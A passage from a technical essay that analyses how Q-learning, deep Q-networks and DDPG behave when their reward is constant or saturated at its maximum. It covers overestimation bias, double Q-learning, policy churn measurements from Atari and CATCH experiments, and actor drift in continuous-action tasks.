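Suppose two actions are each worth 100, and their estimates are 99.9 and 100.1. Then C = 0.01 and m = 2, so the bound is 100.1, which equals the higher estimate. With four actions and the same C, the bound is about 100.058. The highest estimate would equal this bound if three estimates were about 100.058 and the fourth were about 99.827.

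The proof is by contradiction. Suppose every error were below √(C/(m − 1)). Since the errors sum to zero, at most m − 1 of them can be positive, which limits their total. The negative errors must have the same total size, which limits how large each can be. The squared errors would then add up to less than mC, but by definition they add up to mC.

The theorem holds wherever the errors come from and whether or not they are independent, but only if they cancel out across the state's actions. They don't always cancel out. An agent that starts from 0 and has only reached estimates around 50 can underestimate every action, as the first agent in the two-action example did. Even then, its highest estimate must exceed the average of its estimates by at least the same amount, with C measured around that average.

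The lower bound falls as the number of actions grows, but the typical bias rises. For independent errors uniform on [−1, 1], van Hasselt and colleagues show that the expected bias is exactly

(m − 1)/(m + 1)

The maximum is below x only if all m errors are below x. This has probability ((1 + x)/2)^m, and averaging over this distribution gives the formula. The bias is 1/3 for two actions, 0.6 for four and about 0.89 for eighteen, the number of joystick actions in the full Atari set. If the errors lie within ±0.1, the bias is a tenth as large.

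Gaussian errors lead to the same conclusion. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulates the bias and finds that it drops sharply once the best action is clearly ahead. For M tied actions whose errors have standard deviation σ, *QSIM* (2026) bounds the bias by σ√(2 ln M). M can be very large when several agents act together. Five agents with four actions each have 1,024 joint actions, and if all of them are tied, the bound is about 3.7σ.

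Van Hasselt and colleagues also illustrate the effect with ten actions that have equal true values in every state, although those values vary from state to state. They fit a separate curve to each action's exact values, leaving out a different pair of neighboring states for each action. The curves differ, and their maximum lies above the true value almost everywhere. An agent that acted on these curves would prefer different actions in different states, only because each action's data was missing different states.

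### How small errors add up

Bootstrapping feeds the bias back into later targets. A model used by Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, makes this easy to calculate. In each round of learning, every estimate moves to its target and then receives a random error. For a reward stuck at 1 and γ = 0.99,

new Q(a) = 1 + 0.99 · (highest old Q) + error(a)

Suppose there are four actions, and in every round each action's estimate gets a fresh error, independent of the others and uniform within ±0.1. The highest of the four errors averages 0.06. If the highest estimate settles at an average of M, then M = 1 + 0.99M + 0.06, so M = 106. An individual estimate averages 1 + 0.99 × 106 = 105.94. Errors of at most 0.1 therefore raise the learned values almost 6 above the ceiling of 100. Starting from 100, the estimates cover half of that distance in 69 rounds.

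However, the four estimates share the same target, so they never differ by more than 0.2. Nearly all of the overestimation is common to all four actions and doesn't affect which one the learner chooses.

In this model, each action has a one in four chance of being the greedy action in any round, so the greedy action changes in 75% of rounds. If each action instead draws its error once and keeps it, the highest estimate still averages 106 across many agents, but each agent takes the same action forever. The average overestimation therefore doesn't determine how often an agent switches actions.

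The figure of 105.94 depends mainly on the assumption that errors are independent across actions. If all four actions shared the same error, taking the maximum would add no bias. In *ADDQ*, Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025) call independent noise a rather special assumption and leave it out of their own analysis. In a deep Q-network, where some shared error is likely, the real bias could be well below what the model predicts for errors of this size.

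Learned values do exceed the ceiling in practice. Thrun and Schwartz trained a simulated robot to reach a goal that gave a reward of 1, which was also the highest true value any action could have. One of the less successful networks often overestimated values by 10 or more. Van Hasselt and colleagues found overestimation in all 49 Atari games they tested, though by varying amounts. Neither study used saturated reward, so these results show only that networks can produce such errors.

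Random rewards cause Q-learning to overestimate action values even when it stores them in a table. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) simulated roulette with an agent that could place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away. Nearly all the bets had the same expected loss of about 5 cents, and γ was 0.95. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. The bets were rightly almost tied, but Q-learning valued them all far above walking away, which was worth $0. A reward stuck at 1 has no such randomness, but if a network overestimates the value of continuing, an action that ends the run still falls even further behind.

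### Trying an overrated action

When a greedy agent takes an action because its estimate is too high, it then updates that estimate. The target contains the real reward, so the estimate comes down. In the two-action example, any highest estimate Q above 10 has a target of 1 + 0.9Q, which is less than Q. This is why an agent that starts from 12 alternates between the actions. A greedy agent doesn't correct underrated actions, because it never tries them. Schaul and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which an agent learned from data that another copy of it had generated. It often learned poorly, apparently because it could not test its own mistakes.

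The learner corrects an overestimate slowly when the action leads back to the same state. The inflated estimate is part of its own target, so the target contains 90% of the error, and an update with a step size of 0.1 removes only 1% of it. The learner corrects an underrated action faster because that action's target uses the other action's higher estimate. Each try removes 10% of the gap between the underrated action's estimate and its target.

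*Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) works through nearly the same example, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 0 for both actions. The first action's estimate starts 20 below its true value and receives 90% of the updates, while the second's starts 1 above and receives 10%. With a step size of 0.05, Lee's formulas for the average updates imply that the overestimate takes about 1,390 steps to halve, while the much larger underestimate disappears in about 69. The first action then becomes overestimated too, because its target includes the inflated estimate of the second, which remains the greedy action throughout.

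Lee fixed the proportion of updates in advance. A greedy agent would instead take the overrated action at every step, and the error in that action's estimate would halve in about 138 steps. The agent would still prefer that action, because the error shrinks without changing sign. Its choice would change only if the overrated estimate fell below another one.

### Double Q-learning

Q-learning overestimates because it uses the same numbers to pick the best next action and to value it. Van Hasselt's double Q-learning keeps two tables, A and B, and updates a randomly chosen one after each step. To update A, it finds the action with the highest estimate in A but uses B's estimate of that action in the target. An action whose value is too high in A by chance will not usually be too high in B as well.

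Van Hasselt proves that double Q-learning, with two independent sets of unbiased estimates, never overestimates the best value on average. It underestimates only if A might pick a suboptimal action. When all actions tie, every pick is a best action, so the bias is zero. Ren and colleagues confirm this for repeated updates in their model. In a state where both actions earn 1 forever and γ is 0.99, double Q-learning settles at the correct value of 100 even with errors as large as ±1. The same errors would push ordinary Q-learning's highest estimate to about 133.

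*Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that seem to contradict this. The agent had one state and between 20 and 80 actions, all with random rewards that averaged 0. After 10,000 steps, Q-learning's highest estimate was above the true value of 0 and double Q-learning's was below it. Both errors grew with the number of actions. This is probably because both tables learned from the agent's own choices. The proof requires unbiased estimates, but an action whose early rewards happen to be low is tried less often, so its estimate stays low for longer. Constant rewards would remove these chance low rewards, but not a network's approximation errors.

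None of this gives the agent a reason to choose one tied action over another. Van Hasselt's version chooses the action with the highest average across the two tables. If both tables start at 0 in the two-action example, the first action tried gets a positive average and the other stays at 0, so the agent keeps choosing the first, as before. In the model with random errors, one action still has the highest average, and chance determines which one.

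Double Q-learning can even hide a real difference between actions. Ren and colleagues add a second state, in which staying earns 1.1 per step and leaving leads to the state with a constant reward of 1. Staying forever is worth 110, 10 more than leaving. With errors of up to ±1, double Q-learning has a balance point at which the agent stays only 62.2% of the time. Because it leaves so often, the second state is worth only 100.16. The estimates for staying and leaving then differ by about 0.26 on average, and the errors are large enough to keep the agent choosing wrongly. Ren and colleagues compare such points to saddle points in optimization, where learning can stall without being permanently stuck. This matters for conditional saturation because an agent that often breaks the condition will undervalue keeping it.

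Deep networks use versions of the method that need less computation. In Double DQN, which van Hasselt and colleagues introduced, the current network picks the next action and an older copy of it estimates that action's value. The two networks are not independent, and they are identical immediately after each copy, so the method briefly becomes ordinary Q-learning. Another version, clipped double Q-learning, uses the smaller of the two estimates for the chosen action. With four tied actions and errors within ±0.1, the learned values would be about 99.3, slightly below the ceiling instead of 6 above it.

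### Limiting targets to the ceiling

If the designer knows the maximum reward, a simpler remedy is to cap every target at r_max/(1 − γ). No true value can exceed this ceiling, so the cap never makes an inflated target worse. In the two-action example with estimates of 12, the target becomes 10 instead of 11.8, and each update removes 10% of the excess instead of 1%. The estimates come within 0.01 of the ceiling in about 100 steps instead of 1,050. The agent still alternates between the actions as the estimates fall, and a start from 0 still leads to lock-in, because the targets never reach the ceiling.

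In the four-action model, limiting the targets would keep the average estimate just under 100 instead of at 105.94. Each estimate would still have its own error, added after the target was set, so the choice of greedy action would be as arbitrary as before.

By contrast, limiting the estimates themselves to guard against inflated values can turn random errors into a clear preference for actions near the top of the list. Suppose the four estimates are scattered evenly around 100 and the program reduces any above 100 to exactly 100. Each estimate then has a 50% chance of ending up at 100, and two or more tie there about 69% of the time. If the program breaks ties by taking the first action on the list, it chooses the four actions about 52%, 27%, 14% and 8% of the time, in list order. Without the limit, it would choose each one 25% of the time.

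Limiting targets can also erase a real difference between actions if the estimates are already too high. In the button example, suppose the learned value of the next state has risen to 106. The target is 105.94 for holding the button and 104.94 for releasing it for one step, so the gap is still correct at 1. If the designer then limits targets to 100, both become 100, and the agent cannot learn that holding is better until the value of the next state falls below about 101. If the limit had been in place from the start, the value would not have risen so far and most of the gap would have remained.

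## Experiments with discrete actions: greedy choices that keep changing

When the reward is constant, a table-based agent may repeat one action forever or switch at every update, depending on its starting estimates and the order of its updates. For deep Q-networks, the closest controlled evidence comes from Schaul and colleagues, who counted how often the greedy action changes during ordinary training. They found that it changes rapidly and called this policy churn. They did not test a constant maximal reward, but some of their experiments include states where several actions tie, and in two runs the agent scored nothing, so its reward was always zero.

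### Measuring policy churn

The measure compares the policy before an update, π, with the policy after it, π′. In a single state s it is

W(π, π′ | s) = ½ · Σ over a of |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)|

where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a. If the greedy action changes from left to right, the probability of left falls from 1 to 0 and that of right rises from 0 to 1, so W = 1. If the greedy action stays the same, W = 0. Averaged over many states, W is the fraction of states in which the greedy action changed.

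Schaul and colleagues drew the states from the agent's replay buffer. They compared the current network with its older copy, which supplies the learning targets, when the copy was exactly one update behind. The measure ignores how far the estimates moved and whether switching actions reduced the reward. A change of 0.001 counts as a full switch if it reverses the order of two nearly equal estimates, but raising every estimate by 10 does not count.

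### Churn on Atari games

The experiments used two agents on 15 Atari games, with three training runs per game that differed only in random seed. DoubleDQN has 1.7 million parameters, plays one copy of the game and learns from 32 stored steps per update. R2D2 has 5.5 million parameters and a recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next. It plays 192 copies of the game in parallel and learns from 2,560 steps per update. The agents also differ in optimizers, action sets and treatment of rewards.

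The greedy action changed in about 9% of states per update for DoubleDQN and about 6% for R2D2. Over the roughly ten million updates of a full DQN run, a rate near 10% means about a million changes per state on average. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 people who build such agents, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes for the greedy action to change in 10% of states. Their median guess was 1,000, but the measured number is about one.

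For comparison, a network learning to classify handwritten digits changed its label for the average image about ten times during training, which took 1,000 to 10,000 updates, a rate of 0.1% to 1% per update.

Churn continued after the score had stopped improving. Late in training on Pong, where DoubleDQN's play was arguably optimal, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update. So most of these late changes were probably not improvements.

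However, the changes do not keep accumulating. In most games, R2D2's greedy policy differed from its earlier version in 20% to 60% of states after a few dozen updates, and the figure then rose little. If every state had an independent 6% chance per update of switching its greedy action to a random other one, about 69% of states would differ after 20 updates and 94% after 100. Schaul and colleagues suggest that churn affects only a subset of states. The figure would also stay lower if the greedy action in a state alternated between the same two actions.

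The game Skiing was an exception. In each comparison, R2D2's greedy action had changed in either all of the sampled states or none of them. Schaul and colleagues infer that the learned Q-values hardly depended on the state, so the same action ranked highest everywhere. With a stuck reward, the true Q-values do not depend on the state at all, so a network that learned them well might also prefer one action everywhere, then switch to another everywhere at once. But R2D2 failed to learn Skiing, so the pattern may be a general symptom of failing to learn.

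### CATCH, where the true gaps are known

Nobody can compute the true action gaps in Atari games, so it is hard to tell whether a switch happened between tied actions. Schaul and colleagues therefore turned to CATCH, a toy game in which a ball falls down a small grid and the agent moves a paddle left or right or leaves it still. The game has few enough states to calculate Q* exactly.

In most CATCH states, more than one action is optimal. While the ball is high up, the agent can waste a move and make up for it later, just as an agent with 1,000 steps to repair a sensor loses nothing by waiting. The true gap becomes positive when the ball is diagonally above the paddle and the agent must move now or miss.

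The experiment trained a small DQN-like agent with 1,000 different seeds and recorded where its greedy action changed. After the agent had learned to play perfectly, the changes became concentrated in states whose true gap is zero. In the critical states, the greedy action changed less often as training went on.

Of the experiments here, this one is the most informative about saturation. In a zero-gap state, at least two actions tie for the best value, although the third may still miss the ball. The agent's choices in these states kept changing long after its performance had settled. A network can thus learn to choose consistently where only one action is right, while its choices in states with ties drift. One would expect roughly the same under conditional saturation, where the agent would consistently keep the reward but shift among the actions that keep it. The experiment is weaker evidence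 about the stuck register, where there are no critical states. The CATCH network had to keep fitting values that differ between states, and updates meant for the critical states could disturb the tied ones.

When the paddle stands against a wall with the ball directly above it, staying still and pushing into the wall have the same effect. The greedy action rarely changed in these states early in training, but it changed often well after convergence. Schaul and colleagues presume that the agent first had to learn that the two actions are equivalent. If so, an agent whose reward gets stuck at its maximum partway through its life would not start changing its greedy action often in every state at once. Some of the gaps between action values that it learned on its earlier task would remain for a while and preserve some of its old behavior.

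Other things being equal, the greedy action also changed more in states that the agent updated more often. Every game began with the paddle in the centre, and the starting states had disproportionately high churn. The difference disappeared when the paddle started in random positions.

Random tie-breaking can produce churn by itself. In another CATCH experiment, Schaul and colleagues trained a network to copy the optimal policy directly. The network's choices kept changing after it had learned to play perfectly when that policy's ties were broken at random, but changed little when they were broken deterministically.

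### Policy null spaces

An agent can change its greedy action a million times per state and still play well if most of the changes make no difference. For example, moving left or right while falling may change nothing, and going up and then left may lead to the same place as going left and then up. Schaul and colleagues define the null space of a policy as the set of all policies that have the same value as it in every state. The size of a null space is the largest W between any two policies in it, so it ranges from 0, when the set contains no other policy, to 1, when two policies in the set disagree in every state.

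With the stuck register, every policy has a value of 100 in every state, so the null space contains all policies and has size 1. Churn can't take the agent out of this space, so the agent never loses reward that would push it back toward its earlier behavior. Two policies drawn at random from the space would disagree, on average, in 75% of states when there are four actions and in 94% when there are eighteen.

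Under conditional saturation, the null space of an optimal policy is smaller because it contains only policies that maintain the condition. Churn within this space does not lower the agent's reward, but a change that broke the condition would, and the agent could learn from that drop.

A large null space permits churn but does not cause it, because a frozen network has the same null space as a learning one and no churn.

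### Why the greedy action changes

Schaul and colleagues think that churn needs both a noisy learning process and a nonlinear network in which each update can affect every state and action. The noise may come from small batches, large learning rates, random targets or data that cover some actions better than others.

They reached this view by removing possible causes one at a time. After 50 million frames of normal DoubleDQN training on five games, they let a fixed copy of the policy generate all further data. Churn stayed high, so changing data is not the main cause. They then replaced the bootstrapped targets with returns the fixed policy had obtained, and churn stayed at a similar level. But churn dropped sharply when they froze every layer of the network except the last, which made the estimates a linear function of fixed features. Much of the churn came back when they let two layers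 learn.

This result means that the Atari figures, and the prediction of constantly shifting choices, apply mainly to deep networks. A saturated agent that uses a table or a linear function might rarely change its choices, like the greedy table-based agent that locks onto its first action.

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn*, give an approximate formula for the change in a Q-value that was not part of the training batch. If the network trains on state s and action a, the estimate for another pair (s̄, ā) changes by about

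α · k(s̄, ā; s, a) · δ(s, a)

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the temporal-difference error, the target minus the current estimate. The factor k measures how strongly the two estimates depend on the same parameters. It is the dot product of their gradients, where each gradient lists how much an estimate responds to a small change in each parameter. In a table, k is zero for any two different entries. If α · k is 0.05 in a network, an error of 0.4 in the trained estimate shifts the other one by 0.02, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two actions whose estimates are 0.01 apart.

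The formula matters for constant reward because δ can vanish. Suppose the reward is stuck at 1, γ is 0.99 and all estimates equal Q. The error is then

δ = 1 + 0.99Q − Q = 1 − 0.01Q

This is 1 when the estimates are at 0, 0.5 at 50, and 0 at the ceiling of 100. A network can represent a constant of 100 perfectly, so there is a point at which learning no longer changes anything. Games with varying values rarely have such a point.

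The estimates could take a long time to approach 100. DoubleDQN refreshes the copy of the network that supplies its targets every 7,500 updates. Even if the network fitted each set of targets perfectly, each refresh would close only 1% of the remaining gap to 100. Starting from 0, the estimates would need 459 refreshes, or about 3.4 million updates, to reach 99. That is about a third of a full training run, and the updates keep changing the network throughout.

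A shrinking error also does not guarantee fewer switches. When the true gap between two actions' values is zero, the learned gap consists entirely of errors, and it may shrink along with the changes made by each update. A shift of 0.0002 in the difference between two estimates can reverse a learned gap of 0.0001, just as a shift of 0.02 can reverse a gap of 0.01. The optimizer can also keep these shifts large. DoubleDQN uses RMSProp, which divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so smaller errors do not lead to proportionally smaller steps until the gradients are tiny.

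### Evidence for less churn under constant reward

Among the Atari results, two failed runs of Freeway come closest to a constant reward. In this game, the player scores by getting a chicken across a busy road. One of the three DoubleDQN runs learned to play well, while the other two collapsed to a score of zero and stayed there. From then on, they received a reward of 0 at every step, like an agent whose register is stuck at 0. They churned much less than the successful run.

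Tang and Berseth's formula offers one explanation. If all rewards are 0 and the estimates are near 0, the errors are near 0 and the network barely changes. By the same reasoning, an agent with its reward stuck at 1 should churn less once its estimates have settled near the ceiling, but they must first make a long climb that a reward of 0 doesn't require. The failed networks may also have broken down internally and become unable to respond to updates. These are only two runs, in a game where crossing the road would have earned a reward, so the true gaps were not all zero.

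There is a similar hint in Pong, where the 5% churn late in training occurred with ε = 0.01. When Schaul and colleagues set ε to 0, churn in the converged agent eventually seemed to decay. They do not explain this in detail, but Atari games are almost deterministic, so an agent that plays well without random actions sees much the same frames repeatedly, and the network may come to fit them closely. If so, random exploration also supplies varied data that keep the greedy choices changing. This effect would probably be weaker with a stuck reward, because even unfamiliar data bring the same reward.

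The Atari results also give little support to the idea that ties are the source of churn. R2D2 always has all 18 joystick actions, although many games need fewer. In Pong only up, down and doing nothing matter, so many of the actions are duplicates. If churn came mainly from ties, most switches should be between duplicates, but Schaul and colleagues found no such pattern. They then gave the agent three copies of each action, 54 in all. A random switch to another action would land on a copy of the old one only 2 times in 53, so a preference for copies should have been easy to see, but none appeared.

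The estimates for identical actions evidently differed enough that the agent did not treat them as interchangeable. An agent with a stuck reward may likewise learn sizeable gaps between actions that are all worth the same. The 9% measured on Atari is not an estimate of how often the greedy choice switches between tied actions. However, two actions with different effects can be almost equal in value, so many of the Atari switches may have been between actions with very small value gaps. Schaul and colleagues found less churn when they trained with a method that widens learned gaps.

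The CATCH and Atari results are easier to reconcile if the stage of training matters. In CATCH, a game that a small network can learn to play perfectly, changes in the greedy action were concentrated in tied states only well after convergence. On Atari, most networks are still far from accurate when training ends, and their errors change the ranking of actions with unequal values as well as those with equal values.

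The evidence suggests substantial churn while the value estimates rise toward their maximum, and less afterwards. How much less is unclear, and might depend on the optimizer as much as on the reward.

### How churn appears in behavior

DoubleDQN updates once every 16 frames, or about a quarter of a second of play, and makes four decisions in that time. Its greedy policy is fixed between updates, so if it returns to a state before the next update, it takes the same action there, apart from any random exploration. After the update, its greedy action changes in a small share of states.

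Churn looks quite different from ε-greedy exploration, which inserts isolated random actions that the following greedy actions often undo. Under ε-greedy exploration, a robot moving down a hallway with its reward stuck at maximum would occasionally take a random action but keep heading in the same direction. Under churn, it might turn left at the end of the hallway every time for a while and then, after some update, turn right every time, even though both turns earn the same reward.

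Schaul and colleagues showed that churn changes what an agent does. With ε set to 0, DoubleDQN still learned well in many games, because its changing greedy policy tried enough different actions. They then removed most of the churn from its behavior by letting it act with the older copy of the network, which changes only once every 120,000 frames. Without random actions or most of the churn, performance collapsed in most games. Refreshing the acting network about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit, so the agent needed far less change than it produced. Removing random actions hurt R2D2 more, and its exploration seemed to suffer in half of the games.

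But an agent with a steady policy can still switch actions often. In *Beyond The Rainbow*, Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024) measured changes in both policy and actions for BTR, a DQN-type agent, after it had trained on 200 million frames of the shooting game Phoenix. They also tested versions without components such as Munchausen, which adds a bonus to the reward that depends on how strongly the agent already prefers the action it took, and IQN, which learns the distribution of returns.

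| Version of the agent | States where one update changes the greedy action | Time steps where the greedy action differs from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Full BTR | 3.8% | 36.6% |
| Without Munchausen | 11.0% | 47.7% |
| Without IQN | 0.5% | 42.2% |

The right-hand column mostly reflects the changing game screen, since even a fixed policy can choose different actions in successive states. The version without IQN had almost no churn but still changed its action on 42% of steps. A log of actions is therefore a poor measure of churn. Detecting churn requires comparing the actions that an earlier and a later network choose in the same state. The averages come from three runs of one game, but they show that the learner's design can change the churn rate about twentyfold in the same game with the same rewards.

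### When learning stops

Network updates cause policy churn, so it stops when they stop. If a designer freezes a network whose reward has been stuck at 1, the agent will always take the same action in a given state. That action depends on the starting weights, the training data and when the network was frozen. A network frozen 100 updates later could choose different actions in many states, and both policies would be optimal.

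The frozen mapping is arbitrary with respect to reward, but it need not look random. A network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so neighbouring states will often share an action. If the network's outputs barely depend on the state, as in Skiing, the agent may take the same action everywhere. In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, the frozen agent ends up in a loop, as the greedy table-based agent did, and leaves it only if ε is above zero.

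Slowing learning has a similar but milder effect. In CATCH, reducing the learning rate tenfold over 10,000 steps lowered the churn after convergence. Schaul and colleagues also ran preliminary Atari tests with an agent that learns a separate policy network instead of acting greedily on Q-values. As its learning rate fell steadily to zero, so did its policy change. So a saturated agent whose designer lowers the learning rate on a schedule will settle into fixed choices even if it can learn nothing more from its reward.

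### Later work on reducing churn

Schaul and colleagues saw churn as a possibly useful form of exploration, but Tang and Berseth treat it mainly as a problem. They trained DoubleDQN on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and found that the share of states with a changed greedy action grew to over 20% as updates accumulated. They argue that churn causes more churn, because unintended changes in the estimates alter the next targets and gradients.

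Their remedy, CHAIN, draws a second batch of stored steps at each update and penalizes the network for changing its estimates on that batch. The penalty is the squared difference between the current estimates and those from one update earlier. CHAIN reduced churn considerably, and DoubleDQN learned faster and scored higher with it. This weakens the case that large amounts of churn are useful, at least in these games.

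For an agent with a stuck reward, such a penalty would make choices last longer but no less arbitrary, because it would hold the network close to its previous outputs regardless of which action they ranked highest. The agent would act more like a frozen one, and its habits from before the reward got stuck might also last longer.

Churn may also get worse as an agent learns a long sequence of tasks. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that gradually lose their ability to learn as their tasks change, a problem known as loss of plasticity. The paper links this problem to the factor k. As a network fits one simple target after another, its gradients for different states become more alike, so an update for one state moves the estimates for many others. This increases churn and makes learning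 less stable. A version of CHAIN for changing tasks raised the total score over 16 games from 55 to 102.

Their main experiments used PPO, which adjusts action probabilities directly, so the figures do not apply to greedy choice, though the mechanism might. They point out that networks tend to learn simple functions and lose distinctions between states when the target is simple. A constant is the simplest target, so a network that trained on a stuck reward for long enough could end up with estimates that all move together across states. Its greedy action might then switch in every state at once, as R2D2's did in Skiing.

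*Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* (2026) limits churn through the network's design instead of its training. Its layers mix a fixed pathway with a learned one, which puts an upper bound on churn. They perform about as well as the best existing methods and also work when combined with them. The amount of churn in a future agent will depend partly on whether its designers use such methods, so figures from 2022 may overstate it.

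Loss of plasticity can also keep greedy choices from changing. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that DQN and its successor Rainbow can lose the ability to update their weights when the environment keeps changing. Only a tiny fraction of the network's units still produced a nonzero output. If the gradients of the remaining units are strongly correlated, each update can shift many choices together. If the gradients are close to zero, updates do almost nothing, and the agent would keep its current choices even while training continued. A long period without churn therefore does not prove that a designer has switched learning off or that the agent has found a reason to prefer its current actions.

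## Experiments with continuous actions: drift to an extreme and then no change

An agent cannot compare its actions one by one if they form a continuous range, such as every torque between −1 and 1 for a robot joint. Many agents for these problems learn a second network that outputs an action directly, and they change that action a little at a time. When the reward is constant, this design can make the action drift to one end of its range and stay there, which is quite different from churn.

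### Following the slope of the critic

DDPG, short for deep deterministic policy gradient, is the standard example. It has two networks. The critic estimates Q(s, a) for any action a, and the actor takes in a state and outputs one action, π(s). DDPG does not search for the action with the highest estimate. It measures the critic's slope at the action the actor currently outputs, and adjusts the actor so that this action moves slightly uphill:

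parameter change = α · (slope of Q(s, a) at a = π(s)) · (how π(s) responds to the parameters)

If raising the torque from 0.30 to 0.31 raises the estimate by 0.02, the slope is 2 and the actor shifts toward a larger torque. If all nearby torques have the same estimate, the slope is 0 and the actor's torque does not change, even if a distant torque has a much higher estimate.

The critic also depends on the actor. Its target is r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′)), which uses the actor's next action, whereas Q-learning uses the best one. Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019) point out in *The Problem with DDPG* that if the critic learns much faster than the actor, it ends up estimating the value of the actor's current policy, however poor.

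Most actors keep their actions within bounds by passing the raw output through tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. During training, the critic's gradient is multiplied by the slope of tanh, which is 1 − a² for an action a. Shamass (2026), in *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, gives this slope as 0.19 when the action is 0.9 and 0.02 when it is 0.99. An actor near its limit therefore changes little even when the critic's gradient is large, and doesn't change at all when that gradient is zero.

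### DRIFT: training without any reward

Matheron and colleagues built an environment called DRIFT, in which no action earns a reward or ends the episode. The state is a position on a line, and an action is a step of up to 0.1 in either direction. They trained DDPG on randomly sampled positions and steps, so the actor's behavior did not affect the data. Every action was worth exactly 0, and the actor's first steps were close to zero.

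The actor moved to a limit within a few updates. Across 10 random seeds, it ended up producing either +0.1 in every state or −0.1 in every state. The critic fluctuated briefly and then settled. Its largest estimate could rise at first, because an update for one state and action also changes the estimates for others.

The drift probably starts with the critic's random initial weights, which make its estimates close to zero but not perfectly flat. Suppose the estimates slope slightly up to the right in most states. Each update then moves the actor to the right, both in the state used for the update and in others. Training gradually flattens the critic, but by then the actor has reached its limit, and a flat critic provides no gradient to move it back. Whether the actor drifts left or right depends on the chance direction of the early slopes.

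A slope of 0.001 can move the actor about as fast as a slope of 1 if the optimizer takes steps that do not depend on the overall scale of the loss. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) note in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* that Adam, a widely used optimizer, takes such steps.

The experiment was small, with ten runs on a line. But all true gaps were zero and the data were random, so the drift must have come from the networks and the way they learn.

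### 1D-TOY: a reward that the actor ignores

The companion task, 1D-TOY, uses the same line but adds a reward. The agent starts at position 0, and any step to the left, however small, earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Otherwise the episode ends after 50 steps. Matheron and colleagues ran DDPG on this task with 10,000 seeds. With Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, which adds smoothly varying random amounts to the actor's output, 94% of runs succeeded.

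This noise is weak at the start of each episode, so the failures might have come from poor exploration. The researchers therefore replaced it with a fully random action on 10% of steps, which gives the agent at least a 5% chance of finding the reward on the first step of every episode. About 99% of runs then succeeded. In all the failed runs, the actor had settled on +0.1 in every state, although the agent kept finding the reward by chance. After each failed 50-step episode, DDPG trained on 5,000 stored steps, and on average about six of them carried a reward.

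Success depended on when the first reward came. DDPG always learned the task if the first reward came within 50 steps, as it did in 63% of runs. The success rate was 96% when the reward came later, and 87% for runs without a reward in the first 1,600 steps. In another version, an optimal policy collected all the data after 20,000 steps, but runs that were already stuck did not recover.

To see why good data did not help, take an actor that outputs +0.1 everywhere and a critic with only two values: 1 for steps that go past the left end, and 0 for all others. The training cycle then runs as follows:

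1. A stored step past the left end has a target of 1, since it earned 1 and ended the episode. The critic already outputs 1.
2. A stored step from 0 to 0.05 earned nothing. Its target is 0.99 times the value of the actor's next action, which is +0.1 and worth 0. The critic already outputs 0.
3. Neither target differs from the estimate, so the critic does not change.
4. At the actor's action of +0.1, the critic is flat, so the actor does not change either, and the next round of training is the same.

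Q-learning would break the cycle at the second step. From 0.05, a step of −0.1 earns the reward, so the best next action is worth 1 and the target would be 0.99. DDPG never uses that value because its actor would not take that step. The optimal policy's data contain many rewarded steps, but the actor's update uses only their states, not their actions or rewards.

Matheron and colleagues prove that this actor-critic pair is a fixed point. They also prove that in any deterministic environment where rewards come only at the end, the true value of a fixed policy has zero slope wherever its slope is defined. In their experiments, the actor drifted right in about half of runs, but only 1% failed. A real network cannot represent the sudden jump from 0 to 1, so most critics smoothed it into a ramp that led the actor back to the left. In a failed run, the critic's estimate dipped between +0.1 and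 the rewarded actions, which left the actor on a local peak.

### From zero reward to maximum reward

Matheron and colleagues tested DRIFT only with a reward of 0. A reward stuck at 1 would be equivalent if the critic were exact. Adding a constant b to every reward raises the true Q-value of every action by b/(1 − γ), which leaves the slopes unchanged. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, show that the actor's update with an exact critic is therefore unchanged. With the stuck register, the true Q-value is 100 for every action instead of 0.

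The learned critic, however, starts well below 100. Sun and colleagues point out that a positive reward shift has the same effect as starting the critic lower. For a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, a critic that starts near 0 learns as if the reward were 0 and its estimates started near −100. DRIFT's critic, by contrast, started near the correct value.

How long the drift lasts depends partly on the slowly updated copy of the critic that DDPG uses to compute targets. If the copy moves 1% of the way toward the current critic at each update, even a critic that fits every target perfectly closes only one ten-thousandth of the remaining distance to 100 per update. Getting from 0 to 99 then takes about 46,000 updates. The critic could in principle raise its estimates for all actions equally, but training changes many weights at once, and when the estimates are around 50, an unevenness of 1% is a difference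 of 0.5 between actions. The actor would have much longer to drift than it had in DRIFT, and might travel from one limit to the other.

The rising value estimates could also keep the actor near familiar actions. When an agent collects its own data, the critic's estimates rise first around the actions the agent takes and more slowly elsewhere. The slope then points toward familiar actions, much as a table-based agent that starts from zero keeps repeating its first choice. Sun and colleagues call this conservative exploitation, and found that a positive reward shift improved agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded steps. DRIFT's uniformly random data rule this effect out, but a saturated agent in deployment might settle near its earlier actions and never reach a limit.

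Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) found in *Reward Centering* that standard methods do much worse when every reward is shifted by a constant. They explain that errors in learning the large common offset can mask the differences between actions. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) report the same weakness in DDPG and four other deep learning algorithms in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*. The actions in those tasks really did differ in value, whereas with the stuck register they do not, so the learning errors themselves move the actor.

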